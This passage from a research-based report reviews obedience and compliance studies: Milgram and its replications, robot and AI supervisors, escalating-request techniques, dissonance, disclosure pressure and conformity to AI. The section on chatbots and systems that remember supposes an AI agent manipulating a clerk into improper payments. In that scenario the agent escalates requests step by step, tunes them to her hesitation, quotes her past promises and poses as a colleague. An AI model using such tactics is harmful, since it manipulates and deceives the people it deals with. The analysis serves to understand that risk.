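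Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have been sceptical, and that Milgram's notes suggest some versions of the experiment were hard to take seriously. Doubt might also explain part of the effect of distance, because it is easier to suspect a trick when the victim is behind a wall. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists have portrayed human nature, cites a historical account suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience. For these reasons, 26 in 40 is a poor estimate of how often people obey in general.

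But doubt can't be the whole explanation, because people also obey when the shocks are real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed when a researcher ordered them to send real shocks to another person. Shocks that an ethics committee will approve are presumably much milder than 450 volts, so these volunteers had less to object to.

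### Later replications

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, and later researchers have stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts. *Obedience to Authority*, by Uzelac and Yang, describes the best-known of these partial replications, which Jerry Burger published in 2009. In his study, 70% of participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version, a difference that could be due to chance. Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse first, and they obeyed just as often as the others. Milgram had found a much larger effect when participants saw two people refuse.

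*New Milgram replication in Poland* (Smith, 2017) reports that Dariusz Doliński and colleagues repeated the short procedure with 80 people in Poland, and that 90% of them pressed all ten switches.

These figures are not comparable with Milgram's 26 in 40, because the short version ends at 150 volts and some of Milgram's participants refused after that point. In the version that Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 reached the end. If the same proportion held in Poland, about 70% would have gone to 450 volts, but nobody can check that.

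### Why people obeyed

Milgram's participants would have lost no money and faced no punishment if they had refused to continue. The main explanations for why they continued correspond to different terms in the earlier model: how bad refusing would be for the person (r), how bad the act seems (d) and how much that judgement counts (w).

Milgram's own explanation was the agentic state, in which people see themselves as the instrument of someone else's will and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. In the model, this lowers w but not d, so they can still think the act is terrible.

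The experiments with real shocks provide some support. Volunteers had a weaker sense of control over their actions, and felt less responsible, when they followed orders than when they chose freely. But they also felt less empathy and guilt, so the act itself may have seemed less bad to them.

Other evidence fits less well. After some of his sessions, Milgram asked people to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, recount that fully obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski also point out that participants might have judged this differently while sitting at the shock generator.

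People who obey sometimes also try to help the victim. In a virtual-reality version of the experiment, participants gave shocks to a computer-generated character but said the correct answers more loudly, as if to hint at them. Scientific American's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, which some of the researchers wrote, treats this as evidence against the agentic state. It does count against the idea that people stop caring about the victim, but it is also what we would expect from people acting against their judgement, who do what they are told while discreetly trying to limit the damage.

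Grzyb and Dolinski tested the agentic state more directly. In Milgram's procedure, the "teacher" only tests the learner, so he has little reason to feel responsible for the learner's mistakes. Grzyb and Dolinski had 40 people spend about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him. Another 40 only tested him. If feeling less responsible makes people obey, those who had taught the learner should obey less.

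Of those who only tested the learner, 90% pressed all ten switches, compared with 77.5% of those who had taught him first. Four people refused in the first group and nine in the second, a difference that isn't statistically reliable. The researchers argue that it is probably real because the odds of refusing were 2.6 times higher among those who had taught, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.7 to 9.3, which includes no effect. The experimenter had to prod those who had taught more often, and this difference was reliable (p = 0.025).

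Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. Teaching someone for eight minutes may make people feel responsible for his mistakes, which would raise w, but it may also make them like him, which would make hurting him seem worse and so raise d. Grzyb and Dolinski didn't measure either feeling, and they suggest that future studies should.

Two other social psychologists, Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who analysed Milgram's counts) and Stephen Reicher, argue that people obey because they identify with the experimenter and believe in the scientific project. They call this engaged followership and reject the picture of people as passive instruments. Milgram himself noted that participants could assume that the pain was momentary and the scientific gains would last.

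The prods are part of the evidence for this view. Only the fourth is a plain order, and it always led to refusal, while the milder ones often worked. Uzelac and Yang describe a later study in which Haslam, Reicher and a colleague found that appeals to science predicted whether people would continue an unpleasant task, but orders did not. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from someone in authority is often an order in practice. They also point out that the study took place online and harmed nobody, so its participants faced no moral dilemma.

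Their more serious objection comes from their own experiment, in which people obeyed just as much when the study was presented as a commercial marketing test instead of a memory study. If belief in science were the main reason people obeyed, obedience should have fallen. The *Meta-Milgram* analysis found no reliable effect of the prestigious setting, although Uzelac and Yang cite it in support of engaged followership, saying that the legitimacy of the science mattered most. It also found slightly more obedience when another apparent participant took over from the scientist, but *Meta-Milgram* suggests that this result is a statistical accident.

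If engaged followership is even partly right, some of the obedience depends on belief. A man who gives a shock because he thinks the research justifies it is following his own judgement, even if he dislikes doing it. His beliefs may not have changed, though, since he could have arrived at the laboratory already trusting science. Similarly, the clerk might pay the unknown supplier because she trusts that head office has its reasons. A safeguard on belief could help her, for example by showing her that head office knows nothing about the payment.

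More recently, Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler have argued that many participants mainly wanted to avoid a confrontation with the experimenter. Milgram had written that people dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". In the model, this dread raises r, although nobody threatens anything. Künstler found that obedience averaged 11% in versions of the experiment where people could stop without a direct clash and 55% in versions where they couldn't, though the versions differed in other ways too.

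None of these explanations accounts for everything that changed the result. Bringing the victim closer probably made the act seem worse, while sending the experimenter away may have made refusing less awkward or left people feeling more responsible. Participants may also have obeyed for different reasons, some because they believed in the research and others just to avoid a scene.

### A robot in the experimenter's place

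One version of Milgram's experiment was a step towards testing obedience to a machine. When the experimenter left the room and recorded instructions took his place, 15 of 40 people still went up to 450 volts. Fewer people obeyed than when he was in the room, but the result shows that some people will follow harmful instructions with nobody there to insist.

In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the short procedure with ten switches, but replaced the experimenter with a humanoid robot. They had 20 people take instructions from the robot and 20 from a professor, and 18 people in each group pressed every switch. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who disobeyed the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who disobeyed the robot both stopped at the eighth.

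The researchers concluded that it made no difference who gave the instructions, but groups of 20 are too small to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, by a standard method for small samples, runs from about 21 percentage points fewer people obeying the robot to 21 points more. Since 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, a significance test (Fisher's exact test) would have detected a difference only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in obedience from 90% to 78%, the researchers would have needed about 140 people in each group.

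Eighteen of the 20 people in the experiment obeyed the robot, so the true rate in that setting is probably between 70% and 97%. We can't tell from this whether more people would have obeyed a professor. The experiment also had no group who could choose the shock level themselves, so we don't know how many would have pressed all ten switches without being told to.

### Boring work for a robot supervisor

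Other researchers have avoided shocks by asking people to do something dull. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people rename computer files under the supervision of a person in a lab coat or a small, childlike robot called Jim. When a participant wanted to stop, the supervisor urged them to continue, much as Milgram's experimenter had. The session ended after 80 minutes or once the participant had objected five times. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% obeyed the human and 46% the robot, even though the researchers had told everyone twice that they could quit at any time.

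The same laboratory later tested robots with different bodies. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) found that about half of participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. They detected no effect of the robot's form or of whether people thought it was autonomous, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, ran a similar study in Poland. Participants changed the extensions of computer files, supervised by either a human or Pepper, a humanoid robot. If they paused for more than ten seconds or otherwise seemed reluctant, the supervisor encouraged them to go on. The obedience rate was 63% with the robot and 75% with the human. Participants also changed fewer files for the robot, an average of 224 compared with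 355 for the human, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. Some may have been resisting without openly refusing, as people sometimes do with a boss they don't respect, or they may have found the robot slow or awkward to work with.

These experiments measure something weaker than acting against one's judgement. People who rename files for 80 minutes are bored and would rather leave, but they may not think the task is wrong. The studies show that a machine can keep people at a task after they have asked to stop, though usually less well than a person can.

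### Unethical instructions from an AI

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI than when it was a human, including in the fourth experiment, which used real incentives. Because these experiments had many more participants than the robot study, they are the better evidence on whether a machine has as much authority as a human when the instruction is unethical.

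Lanz and colleagues found that this was partly because people saw less of a mind in the AI. In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people also followed ethical advice less when it came from an AI supervisor rather than a human one, because they worried less about what the AI would think of them. People complied more when the AI seemed more human. They may therefore find an AI easier to refuse because they don't expect it to be offended or think badly of them. This fits the idea that Milgram's participants were afraid of a confrontation.

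Making an AI more human may not always make people obey it more. University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes a study in which a Pepper robot was less persuasive as an authority figure than as a helpful peer. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that people liked friendlier AI more but were more likely to obey AI that sounded robotic. These findings are more about assistants than about bosses who make unethical requests, so they don't directly contradict Lanz and colleagues.

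People also differ in how readily they defer to an AI. Lanz and colleagues found that age and a general tendency to comply without dissent both affected how people responded to human and AI supervisors. *When Humans Obey AI* introduced a ten-item questionnaire on obedience to AI, then had a chatbot running on GPT-4o instruct people to cheat in a dice game. Those who scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more. They may have been readier to cheat anyway, since high scorers also tended to be less agreeable and to have more of the manipulative and callous traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad.

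### The robot or the researchers?

Participants in a laboratory know that researchers put the robot there, so when Jim told them to carry on renaming files, they could reasonably assume that the university wanted them to. Cormier and colleagues raised the possibility that people attributed the authority to a person rather than to the robot. An operator in the next room was controlling Jim, although the researchers had presented it as a highly advanced AI. Some participants thought the robot might be malfunctioning when it asked for something odd, which gave them a reason to ignore it that they wouldn't have had with a person.

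In the shock experiment too, someone who presses the eighth switch for a robot may be obeying the psychologists who programmed it, and trusting that they wouldn't let it hurt anyone. In a better test, the researchers could tell participants at the start that the shocks must stop at 75 volts, leave the room, and have the robot demand that they go higher. Anyone who continued would be obeying the robot against the researchers' instructions. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when two experimenters disagreed, so it might well fall here too.

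An AI agent at work may need only borrowed authority. If the clerk gets a message from an AI assistant that her finance director set up, it is enough for her to believe that the director wants the payment made and would hear about it if she refused, even if she doesn't regard the software as her boss. She may be wrong about what the director wants or would hear, and she could check by calling the director.

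## Small first requests, commitments and escalating steps

A person with no authority can still make others more likely to agree to a request by asking them for something else first. Social psychologists have studied three ways of doing this since the 1960s. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the requester starts with a small request and follows it with a large one. In the low-ball technique, the requester gets agreement before revealing everything the request involves. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then asks for something smaller.

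### The original experiments and how they have held up

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first foot-in-the-door experiments in 1966. In one, they phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they called again and asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours, go through the cupboards and list every household product.

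Robert Cialdini and colleagues ran the best-known early tests of the other two techniques. In 1975 they asked students in Arizona to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. A comparison group heard only the zoo request. In 1978 they asked students to take part in a psychology experiment, and mentioned that it started at 7 a.m. only after the students had agreed. A comparison group was told the start time before deciding.

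| Technique | Final request | Complied with the technique | Complied without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Let a team list the contents of the cupboards | 53% | 22% |
| Low-ball | Turn up for an experiment at 7 a.m. | 53% | 24% |
| Door-in-the-face | Take young offenders to the zoo | 50% | 17% |

Each group had 24 to 36 people. Later studies have not supported the three results equally well. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no reliable effect in either country. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, tend to find a small effect, and no later experiment has found one as large as the original.

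Door-in-the-face is supported by a better replication. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) put Cialdini's questions to 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. Genschow reports in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* that the pattern of results was almost the same as in 1975. But the people who said yes had only promised to do something. A review by Feeley and colleagues, which Medical Xpress (2012) describes, found good evidence that the technique gets people to agree, but did not support Cialdini's figures for how many then do what they agreed to.

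The clearest numbers are for the low-ball technique, in which people agree to a request before they learn everything it involves. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 experiments with a total of 1,749 people. Of those who agreed first, 53.7% complied, compared with 32.6% of those who knew the full request from the start, so the technique multiplied the odds of complying by about 2.4. The true effect is probably smaller, because the paper included only published articles, and experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. The results also varied a lot. In one experiment, compliance was 75% with the technique and 4% without it, while four others found no increase.

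### Why agreeing once makes it harder to refuse later

The traditional explanation for foot-in-the-door is self-perception, the idea that people work out what they are like partly from what they have done. A woman who has answered questions about soap may see herself as someone who helps with surveys, and so agree to the next request.

*To comply or not comply* reports a telephone experiment on whether a first request changes how people respond to a later one. The researchers asked 30 people to answer 8 questions, which almost everybody will do, and 32 others to answer 50, which almost nobody will. They then asked both groups to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. People who had agreed to the small request were more likely than a control group to accept the medium one. People who had refused the large request were less likely to accept it, perhaps because they now saw themselves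 as people who don't do surveys.

That second result is the opposite of door-in-the-face, probably because the requester had changed. Cialdini explained door-in-the-face by reciprocity. When someone replaces a large request with a smaller one, it looks like a concession, and people feel they should concede something in return. A new organisation hasn't conceded anything, so people don't feel they owe it a concession.

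Dolinski (2009) says that people get several requests a day. If so, one more small favour should hardly change how they see themselves, which is a problem for the self-perception explanation.

Burger and Caputo discuss three explanations for the low-ball effect. People may feel committed to the action, or to the person who asked, or they may worry about looking insincere or cheap if they back out. In two experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person revealed the less attractive terms, which suggests that people felt obligated to the first person. In two others, people complied less often when researchers interrupted them before they could say yes aloud, which suggests that they cared how they looked. But saying yes aloud might also strengthen either kind of commitment, so Burger and Caputo think all three explanations probably contribute.

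If people comply because they now see themselves as helpful, some of their beliefs have changed. If they comply because backing out would let someone down or look bad, the first request has made refusing worse for them (a higher r in the earlier model), and they may disapprove of the second request as much as ever. The low-ball technique is therefore more likely than foot-in-the-door to get people to act against their judgement, though nobody has shown that it does. Most low-ball experiments took place in the field with people who didn't know they were in a study, and Burger and Caputo point out that this makes it hard to find out what the participants thought.

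### How graded steps weaken judgement

A requester can also make many more than two requests. Suppose the clerk's manager asks her to pay an unknown supplier £500 without a purchase order. The next week he asks for £700, then £980, and he keeps raising the amount by 40% each time. After 13 increases she is paying almost £40,000, which she would have refused to pay if he had asked for it at the start.

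She may find it hard to stop because she compares each payment with the one before. When he asks for £980, she has already paid £700, so the new request seems only £280 worse. Refusing would also mean admitting that she was wrong to pay last week, and probably the week before, because if £980 without paperwork is wrong, it is hard to see why £700 was all right. With each payment she makes, she would have more to admit if she refused the next one.

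The earlier model can show both effects, again with invented numbers. The first payment scores 1 for badness and each later one scores 2 more than the last, so the fifth scores 9. The downside of refusing scores 2 at the first request and rises by 1 with each payment she makes, so it reaches 6 at the fifth. If she considers only how much worse the fifth payment is than the fourth, she compares 2 with 6 and pays. If she had judged each payment as a whole, she would have stopped by the third, which scores 5 for badness, while the downside of refusing it scores only 4.

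One of the low-ball experiments gives some evidence that step size matters. In 1989 Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked people to give a total of $2 to the American Cancer Society. They asked some people for the full amount at once, while others first agreed to a smaller sum and were then asked for the rest.

| First request | Second request | Gave the full $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | None | 26.3% |
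| $1.50 | $0.50 more | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | $1.00 more | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | $1.50 more | 10.8% |

With fewer than 40 people in each group, the small step's advantage over asking outright could be due to chance. The difference between the smallest and largest steps is less likely to be. Burger and Caputo also combined the five experiments in which the cost rose by at least half, and found that the technique did worse than asking outright (27.6% against 35.5%), though this difference could also be due to chance. They suggest that a big increase may make people feel tricked, or may seem unreasonable after the first price.

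Each of these experiments had only one increase, so we are inferring that 13 small ones would work on the clerk. The famous example of a long series is Milgram's shock machine, which went up 15 volts at a time. But Milgram never ran a version that started near the maximum voltage, so we don't know how much of the obedience was due to the steps.

### When beliefs follow actions

By the time the clerk makes the last payment, she may no longer think it is wrong. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts that don't fit together, gives one reason why. In their paper on the peg-turning experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith treat the amount of dissonance as depending on a fraction:

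D / (D + C)

Dissonance can be written as the fraction D/(D + C), where D stands for the thoughts that clash with what a person did and C for the thoughts that justify it, such as a reward or a threat. If D is 4, a small reward that makes C equal to 1 gives a dissonance of 4/5, or 0.8, while a large reward that makes C equal to 12 gives 4/16, or 0.25. People should therefore feel the most dissonance, and have the most reason to decide that the act was fine, when the pressure was only just enough to make them do it. A series of small requests may apply this kind of pressure, because none of them comes with a threat or payment big enough to serve as an excuse.

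The peg-turning experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The groups were small, and Festinger and Carlsmith left out 7 of the 27 students they had offered $1, compared with 4 of the 24 they had offered $20. Two of those seven had told the next student the truth, that the work was boring, and another had demanded her phone number so that he could call and explain. These three would probably have rated the work low, so leaving them out may have raised the $1 group's average.

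Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the theory on a much larger scale, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They varied how free students felt to refuse, rather than how much they earned. Two groups wrote arguments for a policy that most students disliked, usually higher tuition fees, and were told that a university committee would use the arguments to make its decision. The researchers reminded one of these groups that taking part was voluntary and simply told the other to begin. A third group got the same reminder but suggested other topics for future committees to look into. According to the usual version of the theory, students who felt free to refuse should change their attitudes most, because they can't explain what they wrote by pointing to the instructions.

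| | Reminded they could refuse | Told to begin | Neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy after (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder had no detectable effect on attitudes, but writing in favour of the policy raised support by about half a point more than writing the neutral essay did.

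Critics of the study point out that students whom the researchers simply told to begin still felt fairly free to refuse, rating their freedom at 4.44 out of 9 on average, so the two groups may have been too alike. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that among students who wrote in favour of the policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that students with strong views may feel less free when they argue the other side and may also be less likely to change their attitudes, which would produce the same correlation. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, only four of which averaged more than 40 people per condition. They agree that their result doesn't disprove dissonance theory.

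The result is also useful evidence on whether people's beliefs change after they act. Only 11% of the students who had the reminder refused or failed to write a one-sided case. Afterwards, the average support for the policy in that group was still only 2.60 out of 9. Most of these students had therefore done something they thought would help a policy they disliked, and they still disliked it. They weren't necessarily acting against their judgement, since a student can oppose higher fees and see nothing wrong with listing arguments for them. But the change in attitude after one such act was small, so it would be a mistake to assume that people generally come to agree with what they have done.

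It is unclear why the students' attitudes changed at all. Those who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than those who wrote the neutral essay, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students who had the reminder and argued for the policy, the most conflicted ended up supporting it least. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier studies by Janis and King in which people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their minds more than people who read one out. If so, writing a note to justify a payment would do more to change the clerk's mind than clicking a button to approve it.

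Nobody in the multi-laboratory study wrote a dozen essays, so it didn't measure how a long series of acts affects people's beliefs. The clerk might make the first payment against her judgement but the tenth with a clear conscience, because by then it seems normal. If researchers asked whether she approved only before the tenth payment, they would conclude that she did. If they also asked before the first, they might conclude that someone had persuaded her. They would need to ask before each payment to see that she acted against her judgement first and changed her mind later. Being asked so often could make her more careful, so researchers could question different randomly chosen people at different steps.

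### Chatbots, robots and systems that remember

Researchers have done little to test whether these techniques work when machines use them, and the requests have been mild. Adam, Wessel and Benlian reported in 2021 that people were more likely to give feedback to a customer-service chatbot if it had asked them for something smaller first. In 2019 Lee and Liang reported that foot-in-the-door also worked for a robot. Neither the chatbot nor the robot asked people to do something they thought was wrong.

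In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strategy of growing commitments did about as well as several other strategies. No group had the same conversation without the commitments, so the result doesn't show what effect the commitments had.

These experiments don't show what an AI agent could do with months of time and a record of every conversation, so what follows is inference. The agent could spread out its requests, notice where someone hesitated and make the next step smaller. If large jumps between requests put people off, adjusting the steps this way could matter more than anything the agent says. The agent could also easily try the same sequence on many people. If a technique raised compliance by 2 percentage points, 200 more people out of every 10,000 would comply.

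A record of past conversations could also make it harder to back out. People forget casual promises, both their own and those made to them, but an agent could quote the clerk's exact words from March, when she said she was happy to help with urgent payments. She might then feel that refusing would make her look insincere.

On the other hand, people may not care much about looking insincere to software. The low-ball effect weakened when a different person made the second request, which suggests that part of it depends on a sense of obligation to someone. In the experiments on AI supervisors, people worried less about what an AI would think of them than about what a human would. If they also feel less obligation to an AI, the low-ball technique should work less well for an agent they know is an AI. It might work as well as it does for a person if the agent writes in a colleague's name.

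Time can also help the person under pressure. Over months, the clerk has many chances to mention the payments to someone or to notice where they are heading. By the last payment, she has sent the supplier about £138,000 in total. A monthly statement showing the running total would make it much harder for her to think of each payment as only slightly larger than the one before.

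## The social cost of refusing

Sometimes one plain request is enough, without authority or a series of small steps. Saying no is awkward and can come across as an insult, and people usually have to do it while the other person waits. Suppose a colleague the clerk barely knows comes to her desk and asks her to approve his expenses without receipts. She can think this is wrong and still find it easier to approve them than to tell him why she won't. In the earlier model, this awkwardness is part of r, what she expects to lose by refusing.

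### Requests to strangers

Bohns, Roghaniziad and Xu (2013), in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions*, compared how often people agree to such requests with how often the requesters expect them to. Students carried what looked like a library book around campus and asked strangers to write "pickle" on a page in pen, explaining that it was for a prank on someone who knew the student's handwriting. Each student had to keep asking until three people had done it. Beforehand, the students expected to need to ask 10.7 people on average. The 23 who finished the task needed to ask only 4.7, so about 64% of the strangers agreed, compared with the roughly 28% implied by the students' predictions.

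In a similar experiment, 44 students asked strangers to sign a form falsely stating that they had heard about a new course. The students expected to ask 8.5 people on average to get three signatures, but needed to ask only 4.4.

Some of the strangers clearly objected to writing in the book, calling it vandalism, worrying about getting into trouble, or asking if they could use a pencil. But nobody asked those who wrote in it whether they thought it was wrong, and some may have thought one silly word did no harm. The result therefore shows that people comply more often than askers expect, but not how often people comply against their own judgement.

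Bohns and her co-authors think the asker focuses on the act and its consequences, while the person being asked focuses on how awkward it would be to say no. In an online experiment, 171 people read about situations such as having the chance to look at a colleague's private messages. Those who imagined making the decision said they would feel less comfortable doing the right thing if a companion suggested doing the wrong one (4.75 out of 7, compared with 5.65 if the companion said nothing). Those who imagined being the companion expected their suggestion to make little difference (4.56 compared with 4.79).

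Roseanna Sommers and Bohns tested a more intrusive request in 2019. In a laboratory, an experimenter asked 103 people to unlock their phones and let the experimenter take them out of the room to check for something. Of these people, 100 handed over their phones. When the researchers described the same request to another group, only 28% said they would agree. The digital rights group EFF reports that 86% of this second group thought a reasonable person would refuse. In a follow-up, the experimenter told people they could say no, and 90% still handed over their phones.

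In a University of Chicago Law School article on the study, *Roseanna Sommers on Consent, Privacy, and the Psychology of Compliance*, the two researchers conclude that refusing is much harder than it seems. People who were really asked to hand over their phones reported feeling less free to refuse than the others had imagined (3.3 out of 7, compared with 4.1). But 56 of the 103 people asked handed them over without hesitating, and only two expressed unease or objected. Many may have had no objection to override, because they trusted the university or complied before thinking about it.

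The gap between how readily people are expected to refuse and how readily they do matters for anyone who relies on refusals. Sommers and Bohns (2024) write in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* that most police searches today rest on the citizen's consent, and that the main legal test is whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. If judges think refusing is easier than it is, they will count some reluctant agreement as voluntary. A company could make the same mistake by assuming its clerks will turn down improper payments. A clerk might even sincerely promise to, because nobody is pressuring her in person when she makes the promise.

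### Following advice one distrusts

The clearest case of belief and action moving in opposite directions comes from six experiments on advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers, one as chooser and one as adviser. The chooser picked one of two lotteries, each played by rolling a die for small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate. The adviser recommended one in writing, then watched the chooser decide.

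In each pair, an adviser recommended one of two lotteries to a chooser. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But most advisers got a prize only if the chooser picked B, and most of these advisers recommended B. Some had to disclose this conflict of interest in a note to the chooser, while others weren't allowed to mention it. In the first five experiments, choosers could see all the prizes, so they could tell which lottery was better without the adviser.

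The table covers choosers whose adviser recommended B. Trust is how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the adviser had put their interests first.

| Experiment | Took B, conflict hidden | Took B, conflict disclosed | Trust, hidden | Trust, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 53% | 81% | 3.35 | 2.86 |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | 3.12 | 2.48 |
| Adviser knows more about the prizes | 64% | 87% | 3.43 | 2.47 |

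When advisers disclosed that they would gain from their advice, choosers trusted it less but followed it more. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser, and in the first experiment they liked their choice less. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar. Once both people know that the adviser will gain, the warning is also a request for a favour, which is hard to refuse face to face. In the model, disclosure made taking B seem worse (a higher d), but it raised the cost of refusing (r) by more.

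The choosers may instead have just been kind. If they decided that giving a stranger a prize was worth a slightly worse lottery, they were following their own judgement. To test this, the researchers changed who disclosed the conflict and who watched the decision, but the adviser's reward still depended on the choice.

| Experiment | What happened | Took B |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Adviser disclosed the conflict | 84% |
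| | Researchers disclosed it instead | 52% |
| Fourth | Adviser disclosed the conflict | 92% |
| | Researchers disclosed it, and the adviser knew | 72% |
| | Researchers disclosed it, and the adviser didn't know | 47% |
| Fifth | Adviser disclosed it and watched the choice | 88% |
| | The same choosers, after the adviser left | 50% |
| | Adviser disclosed it but left before the choice | 59% |

If choosers had been acting only out of kindness to the adviser, the figures within each experiment would have been similar, because the adviser had as much to gain in every row. Trust was also about the same whoever disclosed the conflict, so the differences in the third and fourth experiments came from social pressure rather than from what choosers thought of the advice.

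None of these changes clearly removed the effect. When the researchers disclosed the conflict, about as many people took B as when the conflict was hidden in the first experiment, though this compares separate experiments. Among people who chose after the adviser had left, 59% took B if they knew about the conflict and 15% if they didn't. The adviser would still learn what they had chosen days later, when a voucher did or didn't arrive, so some pressure may have remained. Some people may also have wanted to help the adviser.

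The second chance in the fifth experiment comes closest to the missing test described earlier. Going by the percentages, 21 of 24 people took B in front of the adviser, and nine of them switched to A when they could choose again alone. Those nine probably preferred A all along. Participants knew in advance that they would get a second chance, so some may have said B out of politeness while planning to switch. But this probably doesn't explain much, because the share who took B in front of the adviser was about as high in the experiments where the first choice was final.

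Refusing advice can also look like an accusation. If a doctor says she earns a fee for enrolling patients in a trial, a patient who declines may seem to be calling her corrupt. The same three researchers later studied this problem on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man offered passengers $5 for filling in a survey, then let them swap the money for a lottery ticket worth slightly less on average. Without advice, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he also mentioned that he would get a small bonus, 42% did, although passengers trusted him less. The increase was clear among women but not among men.

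In three other experiments, people only listened to a recorded doctor and imagined being the patient. Disclosure made them more worried about seeming to distrust the doctor, but no more likely to say they would follow the advice, and in two of the experiments less likely. Perhaps the pressure is weaker when there is no real person to offend, or perhaps people can't imagine how strong it would be. The first explanation suggests that a written request from a machine would also exert less pressure, while the second suggests that it could exert more than these experiments indicate.

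### Groups of people and groups of machines

In a group, someone who refuses also stands out. Psychologists distinguish between normative influence, where people go along with a majority because they want acceptance and fear rejection, and informational influence, where they go along because they assume the others know something. Answering in private removes much of the normative influence but leaves the informational kind. In Asch's line-judging experiments, most of the conformity disappeared when participants answered privately, so most of it was probably normative.

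*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test with moral questions. Its 165 participants in Russia considered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group did this on a video call with six actors, who on 12 of the dilemmas all gave an answer that went against common moral views. A second group heard the same kind of answer from what they believed was an AI, but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. A third group heard the "AI" add a sentence or two of justification. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. Participants in the other three groups answered aloud and then also wrote an answer on an individual form.

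Among people who had heard the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the form, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. So participants often said something they didn't privately think after hearing other people, but almost never after hearing the AI.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, but did so by changing their minds. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Nobody recorded participants' views before they heard the AI, and someone who has just given an answer aloud may write down the same one to be consistent. The conformity scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers say the scores measure distance from the control group's answers and that a low score means more conformity, but people who stay close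 to the control group's answers would seem to have resisted. Finally, the failure to find a difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority doesn't show that they had the same effect, because each group had only about 40 people.

In interviews afterwards, some people who had faced the actors said they had feared judgement and felt pressured. One man, who had heard the AI but been given no reasons, asked what an AI could possibly do to him, and added, "A crowd might judge me." These interviews are only illustrations, but they are consistent with the difference between the spoken and written answers.

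*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo et al., 2025) cites two earlier experiments in which people conformed to groups of robots and two in which they didn't. In the paper's own experiment, 17 people chose which of two words better described a set of pictures, heard the choices of two talking robot heads, and could then change their answer. When both robots disagreed with them, people changed their answer in about a quarter of trials. The researchers had picked pictures that both words fitted about equally well, so people could switch without giving a worse answer, and may have switched because they had reconsidered. The researchers didn't collect a separate private answer, so we can't tell whether people had changed their minds.

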